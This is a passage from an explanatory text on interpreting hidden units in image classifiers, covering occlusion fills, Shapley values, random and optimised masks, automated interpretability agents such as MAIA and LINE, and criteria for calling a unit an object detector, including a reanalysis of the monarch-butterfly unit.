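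How unusual a patch is for a network depends on the network's training. Valois and colleagues note that many modern networks were trained on randomly altered images, sometimes including images with parts blanked out. Their method makes rotated, shifted and recoloured copies of the photograph, each with and without the occluder, and measures how much the two sets differ in the layer just before the class scores. The result describes a whole layer, but a researcher could average the drop in one unit's activation over the same copies to check whether the drop persists under these changes.

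Another approach is inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill the masked area with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because the results stay close to natural images. However, the model can restore the content the researcher wanted to remove. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the mask on a photograph of rose hips left small traces of the fruit around its border, and the inpainting model LaMa used them to rebuild the fruit convincingly. Widening the mask by a few pixels covered the traces, and LaMa then continued the background instead.

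Widening the mask doesn't help if the background activates the unit. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An inpainting model replaces a patch of snow with more snow, so the class score hardly changes and the snow looks unimportant. When it replaces the dog with snow, it adds evidence for "husky".

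Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills on two kinds of ImageNet classifier. They measured how much information each fill removed by how far it reduced the class scores. They measured how unusual the altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's own features. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also took the image further from the training data. Picard and colleagues also gave the network images that contained only fill. For most fills, it still confidently predicted a class, so the network doesn't necessarily treat an image as empty when it looks empty to a person.

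In response, they designed a separate fill for each network by optimising an image until every activation in the last hidden layer was close to zero. This fill improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. They measured class scores, and a fill that is neutral for the last hidden layer may still excite a unit in an earlier one. Checking a hidden unit takes one run of the network on an image made entirely of the fill. If plain grey gives the unit an activation of 3, grey is a poor stand-in for missing content, and a grey patch may partly replace the evidence it covers.

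### Averaging over what could have been there

Any single fill is one guess at what the patch might have contained. Zintgraf and colleagues average over many guesses in a method called prediction difference analysis, which extends earlier work by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko. Let w be the content of the patch and x₋w the rest of the image. The probability of class c without knowledge of the patch is

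p(c | x₋w) = Σ p(w′ | x₋w) × p(c | x₋w, w′)

The sum runs over every content w′ that the patch could have, weighted by how probable that content is given the rest of the image. The method then compares the odds, p / (1 − p), before and after:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x₋w)

If hiding the patch lowers the probability of "beagle" from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1. The weight of evidence (WE) is the drop in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, which is 2 − 0 = 2. A negative WE means the hidden content counted against the class.

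A hidden unit has an activation instead of a probability, so Zintgraf and colleagues use a plain difference:

AD = A(x) − Σ p(w′ | x₋w) × A(x₋w, w′)

This is the ordinary occlusion formula, except that it uses the average activation over several fills instead of the activation from a single covered image. If the dog unit's activation is 10 on the original image and averages 6 over ten plausible contents for the snout region, the activation difference (AD) is 4. The same calculation can measure how much a unit in an early layer influences a unit in a later layer, by varying the early unit instead of a patch of pixels.

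Summing over every possible content of a patch is infeasible, so Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten samples per patch by one of two methods. Marginal sampling copies the same region from other images and ignores the surroundings, so it may put a piece of sky in the middle of a dog. Conditional sampling draws the patch's pixels from a normal distribution given the surrounding pixels. For a patch 10 pixels wide, the surrounding pixels were those in the enclosing 14 by 14 region. In their examples, conditional sampling produced maps that concentrated more on the object. For a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling assigned too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

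Conditional sampling therefore gives a high value only to content that affects the unit and is hard to predict from the surrounding pixels. It suits a unit that detects eyes much better than one that detects clear sky, because each sample replaces blue sky with nearly the same blue, so the difference is close to zero. Inpainting fails with the husky's snow for the same reason.

Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to channels in three layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They averaged the difference over every position in a channel, which is equivalent to recording the channel's mean activation. Of the middle-layer channels they show, one responds mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. These descriptions are hypotheses, because they are based on the maps for a few images.

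Averaging over sampled fills is slow. With a patch at every pixel position of an image 227 pixels wide and ten samples per position, it takes 218² × 10 = 475,240 runs of the network. Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for InceptionV1 and 70 for the 16-layer image classifier VGG. Ancona and colleagues considered the improvement over a fixed fill marginal given the extra computation, and kept the fixed fill. That seems the better choice for a survey of many units, but averaging is still useful for checking whether an important result depends on one particular fill.

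### Two parts that work together

Even a perfect fill wouldn't solve the problem of interacting parts. Suppose the activations of two units depend on an eye, a, and a snout, b, each with the value 1 when visible and 0 when covered. One unit computes max(a, b), so either part is enough to activate it. The other computes min(a, b), so it needs both.

| Visible parts | Unit computing max(a, b) | Unit computing min(a, b) |
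|---|---|---|
| Eye and snout | 1 | 1 |
| Eye only | 1 | 0 |
| Snout only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A sliding patch that can cover only one part at a time never produces the last row. For the max unit, covering either the eye or the snout gives a drop of 1 − 1 = 0, so the map is blank even though the unit depends only on those two parts. For the min unit, covering either part gives a drop of 1 − 0 = 1, so the two drops add up to 2 even though the activation is only 1. A patch large enough to hide both parts gives a drop of 1 for either unit, but it works only when the parts are close together, and it also hides whatever lies between them.

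Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n, which a map has if, for every set of n pixels, the pixels' values add up to the change in output when all n are removed together. Single-pixel occlusion has this property for n = 1 by construction. They proved that neither occlusion nor any of the four gradient-based methods they compared can have it for every n unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel can't capture interactions between pixels. They also removed random sets of pixels and compared the actual change in output with the sum of the single-pixel drops. In every experiment, the agreement weakened as the sets grew.

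### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In occlusion, the parts of the image are the players and the unit's activation is the payoff. The method starts with every part covered, uncovers the parts one at a time, and credits each part with the rise in activation it causes. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of uncovering the parts.

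| Order of uncovering | max: credit to eye | max: credit to snout | min: credit to eye | min: credit to snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, then snout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout, then eye | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both parts now receive credit in both units, and the credits add up to the activation of 1. Write v(S) for the activation when only the parts in the set S are visible. The eye's value is then

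φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)]

The second bracket is the drop that ordinary occlusion measures, with everything visible except the eye. The first is the rise when the eye appears alone. For the max unit, all the credit comes from the first bracket, which occlusion leaves out. For d parts, the formula becomes

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain part i, and |S| is the number of parts in it. Ordinary occlusion supplies the term in which S contains all the other parts, and the weight of that term is 1/d. With 16 parts, it is one term among 32,768 and has a weight of 1/16.

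Sarpong and Commey (2026) call occlusion "a single-coalition Shapley estimate" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They say it is unbiased when the covered part is statistically independent of the rest, but the eye and snout example shows that independence isn't enough. Even if the eye and snout varied independently across photographs, covering one of them would still produce a drop of 0 for the max unit and 1 for the min unit, while each part's Shapley value would be 0.5 for both units. The estimate is accurate when the effect of covering several parts together equals the sum of their separate effects.

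Shapley values have a weakness of their own. They are identical for the max unit and the min unit, although one needs either part and the other needs both. To tell the units apart, a researcher can calculate the interaction between the two parts:

I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

For the max unit this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, a sign that the parts can replace each other. For the min unit it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a sign that they need each other. Testing one pair takes four runs, so the test is practical when two parts have already been picked out from a map or by guessing.

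Shapley values also depend on the fill. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product of two inputs, which behaves like the min unit when each input is 0 or 1. If the fill sets both inputs to 0, each gets half the credit. Suppose instead that the fill is a blur that leaves the eye recognisable, so that a stays at 1 when the eye is "covered". The eye then gets no credit in either order, and the snout gets all of it. Correlated parts are also a problem, because most of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over are unlike any picture in the training set. Front views of dogs, for example, nearly always show two eyes.

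An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ runs for an image cut into d parts, or 65,536 for 16 squares, and Sarpong and Commey regard more than about 20 parts as generally infeasible. Researchers usually sample orders at random instead. With 16 squares, 100 random orders take about 1,500 runs, and quadrupling the number of orders halves the typical error. To apply the method to a hidden unit, the researcher records the unit's activation instead of the class score, and can use the same set of runs for every unit in the layer.

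### Random masks and Kernel SHAP

RISE, a method that Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, covers random selections of the image. Each pixel's value is the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. With a hidden unit's activation in place of the score, the formula that Sarpong and Commey give becomes

Rᵢ = (1 / Np) × Σ A(xₙ) zₙᵢ

Here N is the number of masks, xₙ is the image under mask n, zₙᵢ is 1 if that mask leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible.

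Suppose each mask has an independent one-half chance of covering the eye and of covering the snout. When the eye is visible, the max unit's average activation is 1 and the min unit's is 0.5, since the snout is visible only half the time. A background pixel that affects neither unit receives their overall averages, 0.75 and 0.25. The eye and the snout therefore stand out by 0.25 for both units, even though covering either part with a single patch did not change the max unit's activation. Because irrelevant pixels also receive a positive value, only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful.

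Random masks work less well for a unit that needs many parts at once. If it needs four separate parts and each is visible half the time, all four are visible in only one mask out of 16, and the other 15 runs give an activation of zero. If each part is visible 80 percent of the time, all four are visible in 41 percent of masks. Covering less of the image also keeps it closer to an ordinary photograph, but two redundant parts are less often covered together. RISE needs one run per mask, typically thousands per image, and as with sampled orders, the same runs can be used for every unit in the layer.

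Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple model to the results of many masks. The model predicts the activation as a constant plus one number for each visible part:

A ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ

The method chooses the numbers that minimise the squared errors, but gives each mask the weight

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

where m is the number of visible parts and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts out of d. For 16 squares, a mask that leaves one square visible has a weight of 1/16, while one that leaves eight visible has a weight of about 1/55,000. The images with everything visible and everything covered would have infinite weight, so the fit has to reproduce them exactly. With these weights and every possible mask, the solution is exactly the set of Shapley values. In practice, researchers run a sample of the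 masks.

For the eye and the snout, the fit gives 0.5 to each part in both units, so it predicts an activation of 0.5 when only the eye is visible. The actual activation is 1 for the max unit and 0 for the min unit, so the prediction is 0.5 too low for the first and 0.5 too high for the second. These errors are worth reporting with the map because they show an interaction between the parts that the fitted values don't. For a hidden unit, φ₀ is its activation on an image that contains only fill, so the procedure already includes the check for a neutral fill. The method requires one run per sampled mask, plus a separate fit for each unit that takes little compute.

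### Optimised masks

Instead of trying masks at random, a program can search for the most effective one. In 2017, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced meaningful perturbation, which looks for a small mask that greatly reduces the score. For a hidden unit, let m give the degree to which the mask covers each pixel, from 0 to 1, and let xₘ be the masked image. The program minimises

A(xₘ) + λ Σ mᵢ + μ TV(m)

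The first term favours a low activation. The second penalises covering a large area, and the third, the total variation, penalises ragged masks by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The program starts with an initial mask, then repeatedly calculates the gradient of the whole expression and adjusts the mask to lower the expression's value.

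If we ignore the third term and give the eye and the snout an area of 1 each, the loss for the max unit is 1 with nothing covered, 1 + λ with one part covered, and 2λ with both covered. The best mask covers both parts if λ is below 0.5 and nothing if it is above. The method can therefore find redundant parts that a single patch misses, but only if the researcher sets λ low enough. For the min unit, covering one part reduces the activation to zero and gives a loss of λ, while covering both gives 2λ. The best mask therefore covers only the eye or only the snout, which wrongly suggests that the unit doesn't depend on the other part.

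Extremal perturbation, a later version, replaces the area penalty with a fixed area and finds the mask of that size that lowers or raises the score the most. This removes λ, but the choice of area now affects the result in a similar way. No mask with an area of 1 can lower the max unit's activation, but one with an area of 2 can reduce it to zero. Repeating the search with several areas shows the size at which the activation collapses. The reverse search finds the visible region of a given size that keeps the activation highest. It distinguishes the two units, because the max unit needs an area of only 1 and the min unit needs 2.

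The search relies on gradients, so it can fail at the start if the unit's activation has levelled off. Starting from a partly covered image may help. The search might also exploit artefacts, silencing a unit with a mask of irregular specks that hides nothing a person would recognise. The penalty on ragged masks is meant to prevent this.

Optimising a mask typically takes hundreds of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and the process must be repeated for every unit and image. A second network trained to predict the masks would be much faster, but Sarpong and Commey warn that researchers must then check that network too. Random masks are a more efficient way to survey a layer of 256 units, while optimised masks suit a few units that a survey has already identified.

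## What do isolated patches and inserted objects add?

If covering part of an image lowers a unit's activation, the covered content was necessary for the unit to reach its original activation in that image. Researchers test sufficiency by showing the content without its usual surroundings, or by adding it to a picture that lacks it, and checking whether the activation rises.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a unit responds strongly to a wheel only when the wheel is beneath a car body. With invented numbers, its activations might be:

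| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Car with its wheel | 10 |
| Car with the wheel covered | 2 |
| Car body with the wheel above it | 2 |
| Wheel alone on grey | 1 |
| Plain grey | 0 |

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 when an image shows a car's wheel and body together, 2 for the body alone, 1 for the wheel alone and 0 for neither. The unit needs both parts to respond strongly, and the interaction between them is 10 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 7. Either test on its own would miss this. Covering the wheel lowers the activation by 8, which suggests a wheel detector, while showing the wheel alone raises it by only 1, which suggests a unit that hardly responds to wheels. Olah and colleagues describe a real unit of this kind in InceptionV1, a car detector whose weights favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

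An isolated patch can also reveal a feature that occlusion misses. For the unit that needs only an eye or a snout, covering just one of them doesn't change the activation, but showing either one alone activates the unit fully.

### Cropping the top-activating images

The usual way to isolate content is to crop each top-activating image to the receptive field of the position where the activation peaked. In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues did this for a network that locates objects. They ranked candidate regions from many photographs by the activation of one position in the last pooling layer, then displayed the highest-ranked regions with the receptive field outlined. For some positions the regions shared an object, such as a person, and for others a texture, such as an array of dots.

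Girshick and colleagues outlined the theoretical receptive field, which is 195 pixels wide and covers most of the image. Zhou and colleagues used the measured field, which is about 72 pixels wide in the same layer, so their crops include less irrelevant content. But a smaller crop may omit content that affects the unit's activation, because pixels outside the measured field have little effect when tested one patch at a time but may matter together.

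A gallery of crops suggests what a unit responds to but doesn't test it, because the network computed those activations with the surroundings included. Running the network on the crops alone does test it. If someone crops the car pictures too tightly, the gallery will show only wheels, and each wheel will produce an activation of only 1 in this test.

### Stripping an image down

Zhou and colleagues combined both kinds of test in their simplified pictures, which they called minimal image representations. They found that 87 percent of the simplified bedroom pictures still contained the bed. The procedure removed objects that people had outlined, while an earlier version removed regions that a program had marked out. In both versions, they edited the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values, a computer graphics technique that helps the surroundings blend into the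 gap.

The same procedure kept a bookcase in 96 percent of bookstores, paintings in 81 percent of art galleries and a carousel in 75 percent of amusement parks. What remains in a minimal image is enough for the network to classify it correctly. Most of what remains is also necessary in that image, because the procedure stops when removing even the least important object would cause a mistake.

To study a hidden unit, a researcher could use the unit's activation instead of the class score and stop simplifying the image before the activation falls below, say, 80 percent of its original value. For the car unit, the simplified image would keep both the body and the wheel, much as Tanaka's simplified pear kept its head, body and neck.

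Removing one object at a time hides redundancy. For a unit that needs either an eye or a snout, the procedure would remove one and keep the other, and a tiny difference in activation could determine which. Similarly, only 28 percent of the minimal bedroom images kept a wall, but walls may still be useful evidence when other objects are missing.

### Moving one fragment across a plain background

A researcher can also cut out one fragment, place it at each position p on a neutral background b, and compute

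S(p) = A(b with the fragment at p) − A(b)

This map is the reverse of a discrepancy map, because high values mark places where adding the fragment excites the unit. With a fragment 56 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide and steps of 8 pixels, the map takes 22 × 22 = 484 runs, plus one for the empty background.

The map's meaning depends on the kind of unit. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart, so moving the fragment by 16 pixels moves the response by one cell. The channel's maximum stays about the same except near the image border, so the map is informative only if it records the activation at a single position. A neuron in a fully connected layer has separate weights for each part of the grid below it, so its map can show that it responds more strongly when the fragment is, say, at the top of the image.

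The background can also be a picture, such as one of a car body. If the researcher moves the wheel around this picture, the map is high beneath the body and low elsewhere, which shows the spatial arrangement that the car unit requires. Researchers have run related tests on game-playing agents by using patches from Atari screens and by moving objects around mazes.

In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) cut each image into patches that don't overlap and gave the network one patch at a time, without a background. For every channel in the last convolutional layer, they recorded which patch produced the largest total activation and where in the image it came from. They then grouped channels whose preferred patches came from the same places across many images, since those channels probably respond to related content. This method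 suits a survey of a whole layer, but the recorded position doesn't show how strongly a channel responded. Some patch always produces the largest activation, even for a unit like the car detector that barely responds to any patch alone.

### Adding an object to a scene or editing it out

Inserting an object into a scene keeps the context that an isolated fragment lacks. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives an example in which adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised a unit's activation. If the edit is perfect, adding an object changes the activation by as much as removing it again, so a single insertion provides no more information than covering the object would. But insertion lets the researcher choose the scene. Adding the wheel beneath a car body raises the activation by 8, while adding it to an empty grey image raises it by 1, so the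 unit's response to the wheel depends on context.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) named units in a scene classifier, then prompted an image-editing model to remove the named objects from photographs rather than insert them. The activations of the units named "volcano" and "steam train" fell almost to zero. In other cases, the editor left part of the object behind or changed something unrelated. It also sometimes returned an image at a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. A useful control is to have the editor remove something irrelevant from the same photograph, since any drop that follows must come from the editing.

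Simple pasting causes several problems of its own:

- **Borders.** Like a grey occluder, a pasted object brings an outline with it, and often different lighting and sharpness too. Pasting a piece of plain texture with the same outline shows how much of the response comes from the border. Blending the edges softens the outline but can change the object's colours.
- **Scale.** A network usually expects images of a fixed size, so it is tempting to enlarge a crop to fit. Enlarging a 72-pixel crop to 224 pixels makes everything in it three times as wide. A unit that detects dog heads may then have nothing but fur in its field. Pasting the crop at its original size avoids this, and trying several sizes shows how much the unit tolerates.
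- **Context.** A weak response to an isolated fragment may mean that the unit needs other content nearby, as the car unit does, or that an object floating on grey is too unlike the training images. Placing the fragment in several plausible scenes helps to separate the two. Nor can adding content reveal a unit that becomes active when something is absent.

### Automated experiments

Designing such tests by hand for hundreds of units is slow. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system that automates the whole cycle. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that takes text and images, to write short programs that call a set of tools. It usually starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate a unit most. It then proposes an explanation, tests it by generating new images or editing existing ones, and revises it based on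 the unit's activations. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can use a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe what the active regions have in common.

Since nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, Rott Shaham and colleagues used an object detector to build 85 artificial units. Some respond to one kind of content, some to either of two kinds, and some to one kind only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, a captioning model that sees only the top-activating images, in 73 percent of trials, and to those of human experts in about half (53 percent).

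Another experiment tested whether MAIA's judgements about real units are useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues took a classifier trained on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, each of which mostly appeared against its own background, and had MAIA examine 50 units. It picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new final layer using only those 22 units reached 83.7 percent accuracy when the backgrounds were switched, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and 78.6 percent for 23 units chosen with MILAN. This shows that MAIA's judgements can improve a classifier, which a score based only on activations can't show.

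The image tools often limited MAIA. The editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, so Rott Shaham and colleagues instructed MAIA to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. A replacement is easier to generate, but it also adds content that may affect the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 units with MAIA cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer, including reruns for units that got no description the first time.

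In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) applied SAIA, MAIA's successor, to the scores of classifiers and object detectors rather than to hidden units. SAIA tests its explanation by generating images that should score high and images that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't separate, it starts another round of experiments.

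Li and colleagues also built ten artificial detectors that depend on two attributes. Five respond only when both are present, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five respond to either one. SAIA found both attributes in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, while MAIA never found both. Each percentage comes from only five detectors, but SAIA's lower score on the second group makes sense. If wood alone is enough, images of wooden benches score high and most images of other benches score low, so an explanation that mentions only wood passes the check. To find the other attribute, the system has to search for high-scoring images without wood.

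LINE (Zaigrajew and colleagues) replaces the agent's programs with a simple loop. A small language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the name's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another name, for ten rounds. For one unit, "pool table" scored 0.88, "barbell" 0.62 and "weightlifting" 1.46. The unit may need the barbell together with a person or a gym, or it may respond mainly to something else in those scenes. Removing the barbell from the weightlifting pictures would be a sensible next test.

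On the CoSy benchmark, LINE scored 0.95 and the next best method scored 0.84. Roughly, an image generated from LINE's name for a unit activated that unit more than a comparison image did 95 percent of the time. LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, but LINE still scored 0.93 with a different one. Zaigrajew and colleagues also had a separate model rate how well ordinary dataset images matched each name, and correlated the ratings with the unit's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047. Even allowing for noise in the ratings, this is weak support for their conclusion, based on LINE's ranking, that the names fit the whole range of activations. LINE's names are good at describing something that is enough to activate a unit, but much worse at predicting when the unit is active.

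*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to cropped patches with a system called SIEVE. It crops a unit's 20 top-activating images, groups similar crops and names each group, so one unit can have several names. It then generates pictures of each name and counts how many push the unit into the top 1 percent of its usual range. For one unit, 98 percent of the "curly dense coat" pictures did this, compared with only 26 percent of the "small round beards" pictures, although both names came from its top images. The average rate was 86 percent, against 58 percent for the best competing method. But the 86 percent excludes names with below-average rates, which SIEVE discards. Without this step the rate was 73 percent, which is a fairer comparison, though SIEVE also skips units that lack a clear preference.

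It is unclear whether cropping helps. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that it is a viable strategy because Describe-and-Dissect, which names units from crops, had the lowest overall score on CoSy. But Describe-and-Dissect also differs from LINE in other ways, a software bug affected its results on two of the six networks, and it had the highest correlation on both scene classifiers. Ji and colleagues didn't test SIEVE without cropping, so their results don't show whether cropping helped.

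All these systems need a generator that can draw the relevant content in a form the network recognises. SIEVE's success rate fell to 75 percent on a network trained on satellite images, where the generated pictures differed from real ones in perspective and texture. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a person check the names an agent proposes, and makes this practical by first selecting the few dozen SAE features a task needs instead of naming thousands.

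## When is it right to call a unit an object detector?

An occlusion map shows which part of one photograph a unit responds to. To call the unit a "lamp detector", researchers have to judge what the marked regions in many such maps have in common and set a rule for how well the name must fit. They have used very different rules, and a unit can pass one and fail another badly.

### Naming a unit from its top images

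Zhou and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, name the units in their two networks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images with the highest activation, each cut down to the active region using the receptive fields measured with the sliding patch. The worker typed a name for the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and put the name into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to reject before submitting.

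A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the name. If 50 of the 60 images fit "lamp", the precision is 83 percent. About 60 percent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 percent. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, six units each responded to a different type of lamp, 15 responded to buildings, and 115 of the 256 didn't detect objects.

Each worker came up with a name after seeing the images and then graded it on the same images, so a vague name like "animals" could score very well. The 60 top images also don't show what the unit does on the rest of the dataset. For example, a feature in an agent that plays the video game CoinRun looked like a buzzsaw detector but wasn't one.

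### Network Dissection and its 0.04 threshold

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' free descriptions with Broden, a dataset that marks, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. For each unit, they found the activation level that only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset exceed. They enlarged the activation maps to the size of the images, kept the area above that level, and compared it with the marked area for every concept:

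IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of the areas

IoU stands for intersection over union, with the intersection and the union each counted over the whole dataset. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 can describe very different units:

| Active pixels that lie on the concept | Concept pixels that are active | IoU |
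|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 100% | 0.04 |

The unit in the top row is active only on the concept but misses most of it, while the unit in the bottom row is active mostly on other things. The activation threshold also limits the IoU. If a concept covers 12.5 percent of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.04, even when every active pixel lies on the concept.

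Bau and colleagues used the 0.04 threshold to compare networks. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This justifies counting detectors across a network, but it doesn't show that the label is justified for a particular unit with a score of 0.05.

They also showed raters 15 top images per unit. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names, compared with 91 percent of human-written names. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic names, because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns. Conversely, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

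Bau and colleagues also found a reason to name single units. They replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the original units match a wider range of concepts than random directions in the layer do.

### The monarch butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested such names against a much larger set of images. They recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, which is well above Zhou and colleagues' 75 percent standard.

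To judge a unit beyond its top images, a researcher picks an activation threshold and calls every image above it "active". Four measures then describe the result:

- **Precision** is the share of active images that show the class.
- **Recall** is the share of the class's images that are active.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of all other images that are active.
- **Informedness** is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that is active equally often on the class and on everything else.

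The threshold that selects the top 60 images captures only 59 of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs, a recall of 5 percent. Monarchs appear across the whole range of activations, and 72 of them have an activation of zero. The highest informedness Gale and colleagues found at any threshold was 0.82, but they report that more than 99 percent of the images above that threshold were false alarms. They conclude that calling the unit a butterfly detector is misleading.

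The recall of 5 percent is weak evidence for this conclusion. Sixty images can contain at most 60 monarchs, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of 5 percent (60/1,241) at that threshold.

The 99 percent figure needs care as well, because monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the images. Since 72 monarchs have zero activation, the recall at any threshold above zero can be at most 0.94. An informedness of 0.82 then implies a false-positive rate of 0.12 or less. At those values, the numbers of images are:

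| | Active | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,167 | 74 | 1,241 |
| Other images | 86,435 | 633,860 | 720,295 |

The unit is inactive on 88 percent of the images without monarchs, but monarchs are so rare in the dataset that 86,435 of the 87,602 images that activate it, or 98.7 percent, show something else. If half the images showed monarchs, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 89 percent. In the actual dataset, even if a unit were active on every monarch image and only 1 percent of the others, 85 percent of the images that activated it would not show monarchs.

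Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for two of these quantities. Their methods section defines it as the false-positive rate, which is at most about 12 percent here. In their results, it means the share of active images that don't show the class. They put that share above 99 percent, which is slightly more than their other figures allow. If the false-positive rate were above 99 percent, the informedness could not exceed 0.01.

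The criticism is still persuasive after these corrections. A unit that doesn't respond to 72 monarchs and is active on tens of thousands of other pictures isn't a monarch detector in the ordinary sense. It isn't simply a general butterfly detector either, because ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have at most 1,300 training images each and can account for only a small part of the 86,435. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes, which describes the evidence better than "monarch detector" does.

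### How strict should the term be?

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the standard for an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest standard they discuss is the "grandmother cell", a unit that is more active on every member of a class than on anything else. Some small recurrent networks trained on short-term memory tasks contain such units. In AlexNet's hidden layers, the unit closest to this standard was another monarch unit, which 8 percent of the monarch images activated more strongly than any non-monarch image did.

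They also consider a more lenient standard, which requires some threshold to give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. If these are counts of images, a monarch detector would need at least 621 monarchs above the threshold, and fewer other images than monarchs. Even a unit that was active on all 1,241 monarchs could be active on at most 1,240 other images, a false-positive rate of about 0.17 percent. This standard is harder to meet for rarer classes.

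Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a looser standard. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes, with no airplane label in its training data. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer had an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes. The unit separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-airplane images that stay below the activation threshold, so the unit's informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71. Bau and colleagues call it an airplane detector, although Gale and colleagues reject a butterfly unit with a higher informedness of 0.82. The airplane test was harder in one respect, because the network had never trained on ImageNet, but much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "detector".

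Other results are harder to explain as differences in terminology. Gale and colleagues tested units identified as bus detectors in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the Network Dissection work. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which belonged to a bus class. A unit in GoogLeNet had an IoU of 0.11 for buses, but none of its top 100 images was a bus. A unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.15, and 53 of its top 100 images were buses, about 177 times as many as expected by chance. Although the IoU scores are close, only the VGG-16 unit can reasonably be called a bus detector on these images.

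### Evidence for a class without a decision

A hidden unit doesn't have to identify an object by itself, because later layers combine the activations of many units. For a random image in Gale and colleagues' set, the odds of a monarch are 1 to 580. If the image activates the unit, the recall and false-positive rate in the table improve those odds by a factor of 0.94/0.12, or 7.8, to 1 to 74. Four such units with independent errors would raise the odds to more than 6 to 1. Real units make overlapping errors, so it would take more of them, but each could be useful without being a detector.

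If a unit supplies evidence for certain classes, removing it should hurt those classes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues found little sign that selective units were especially important. They measured class selectivity as

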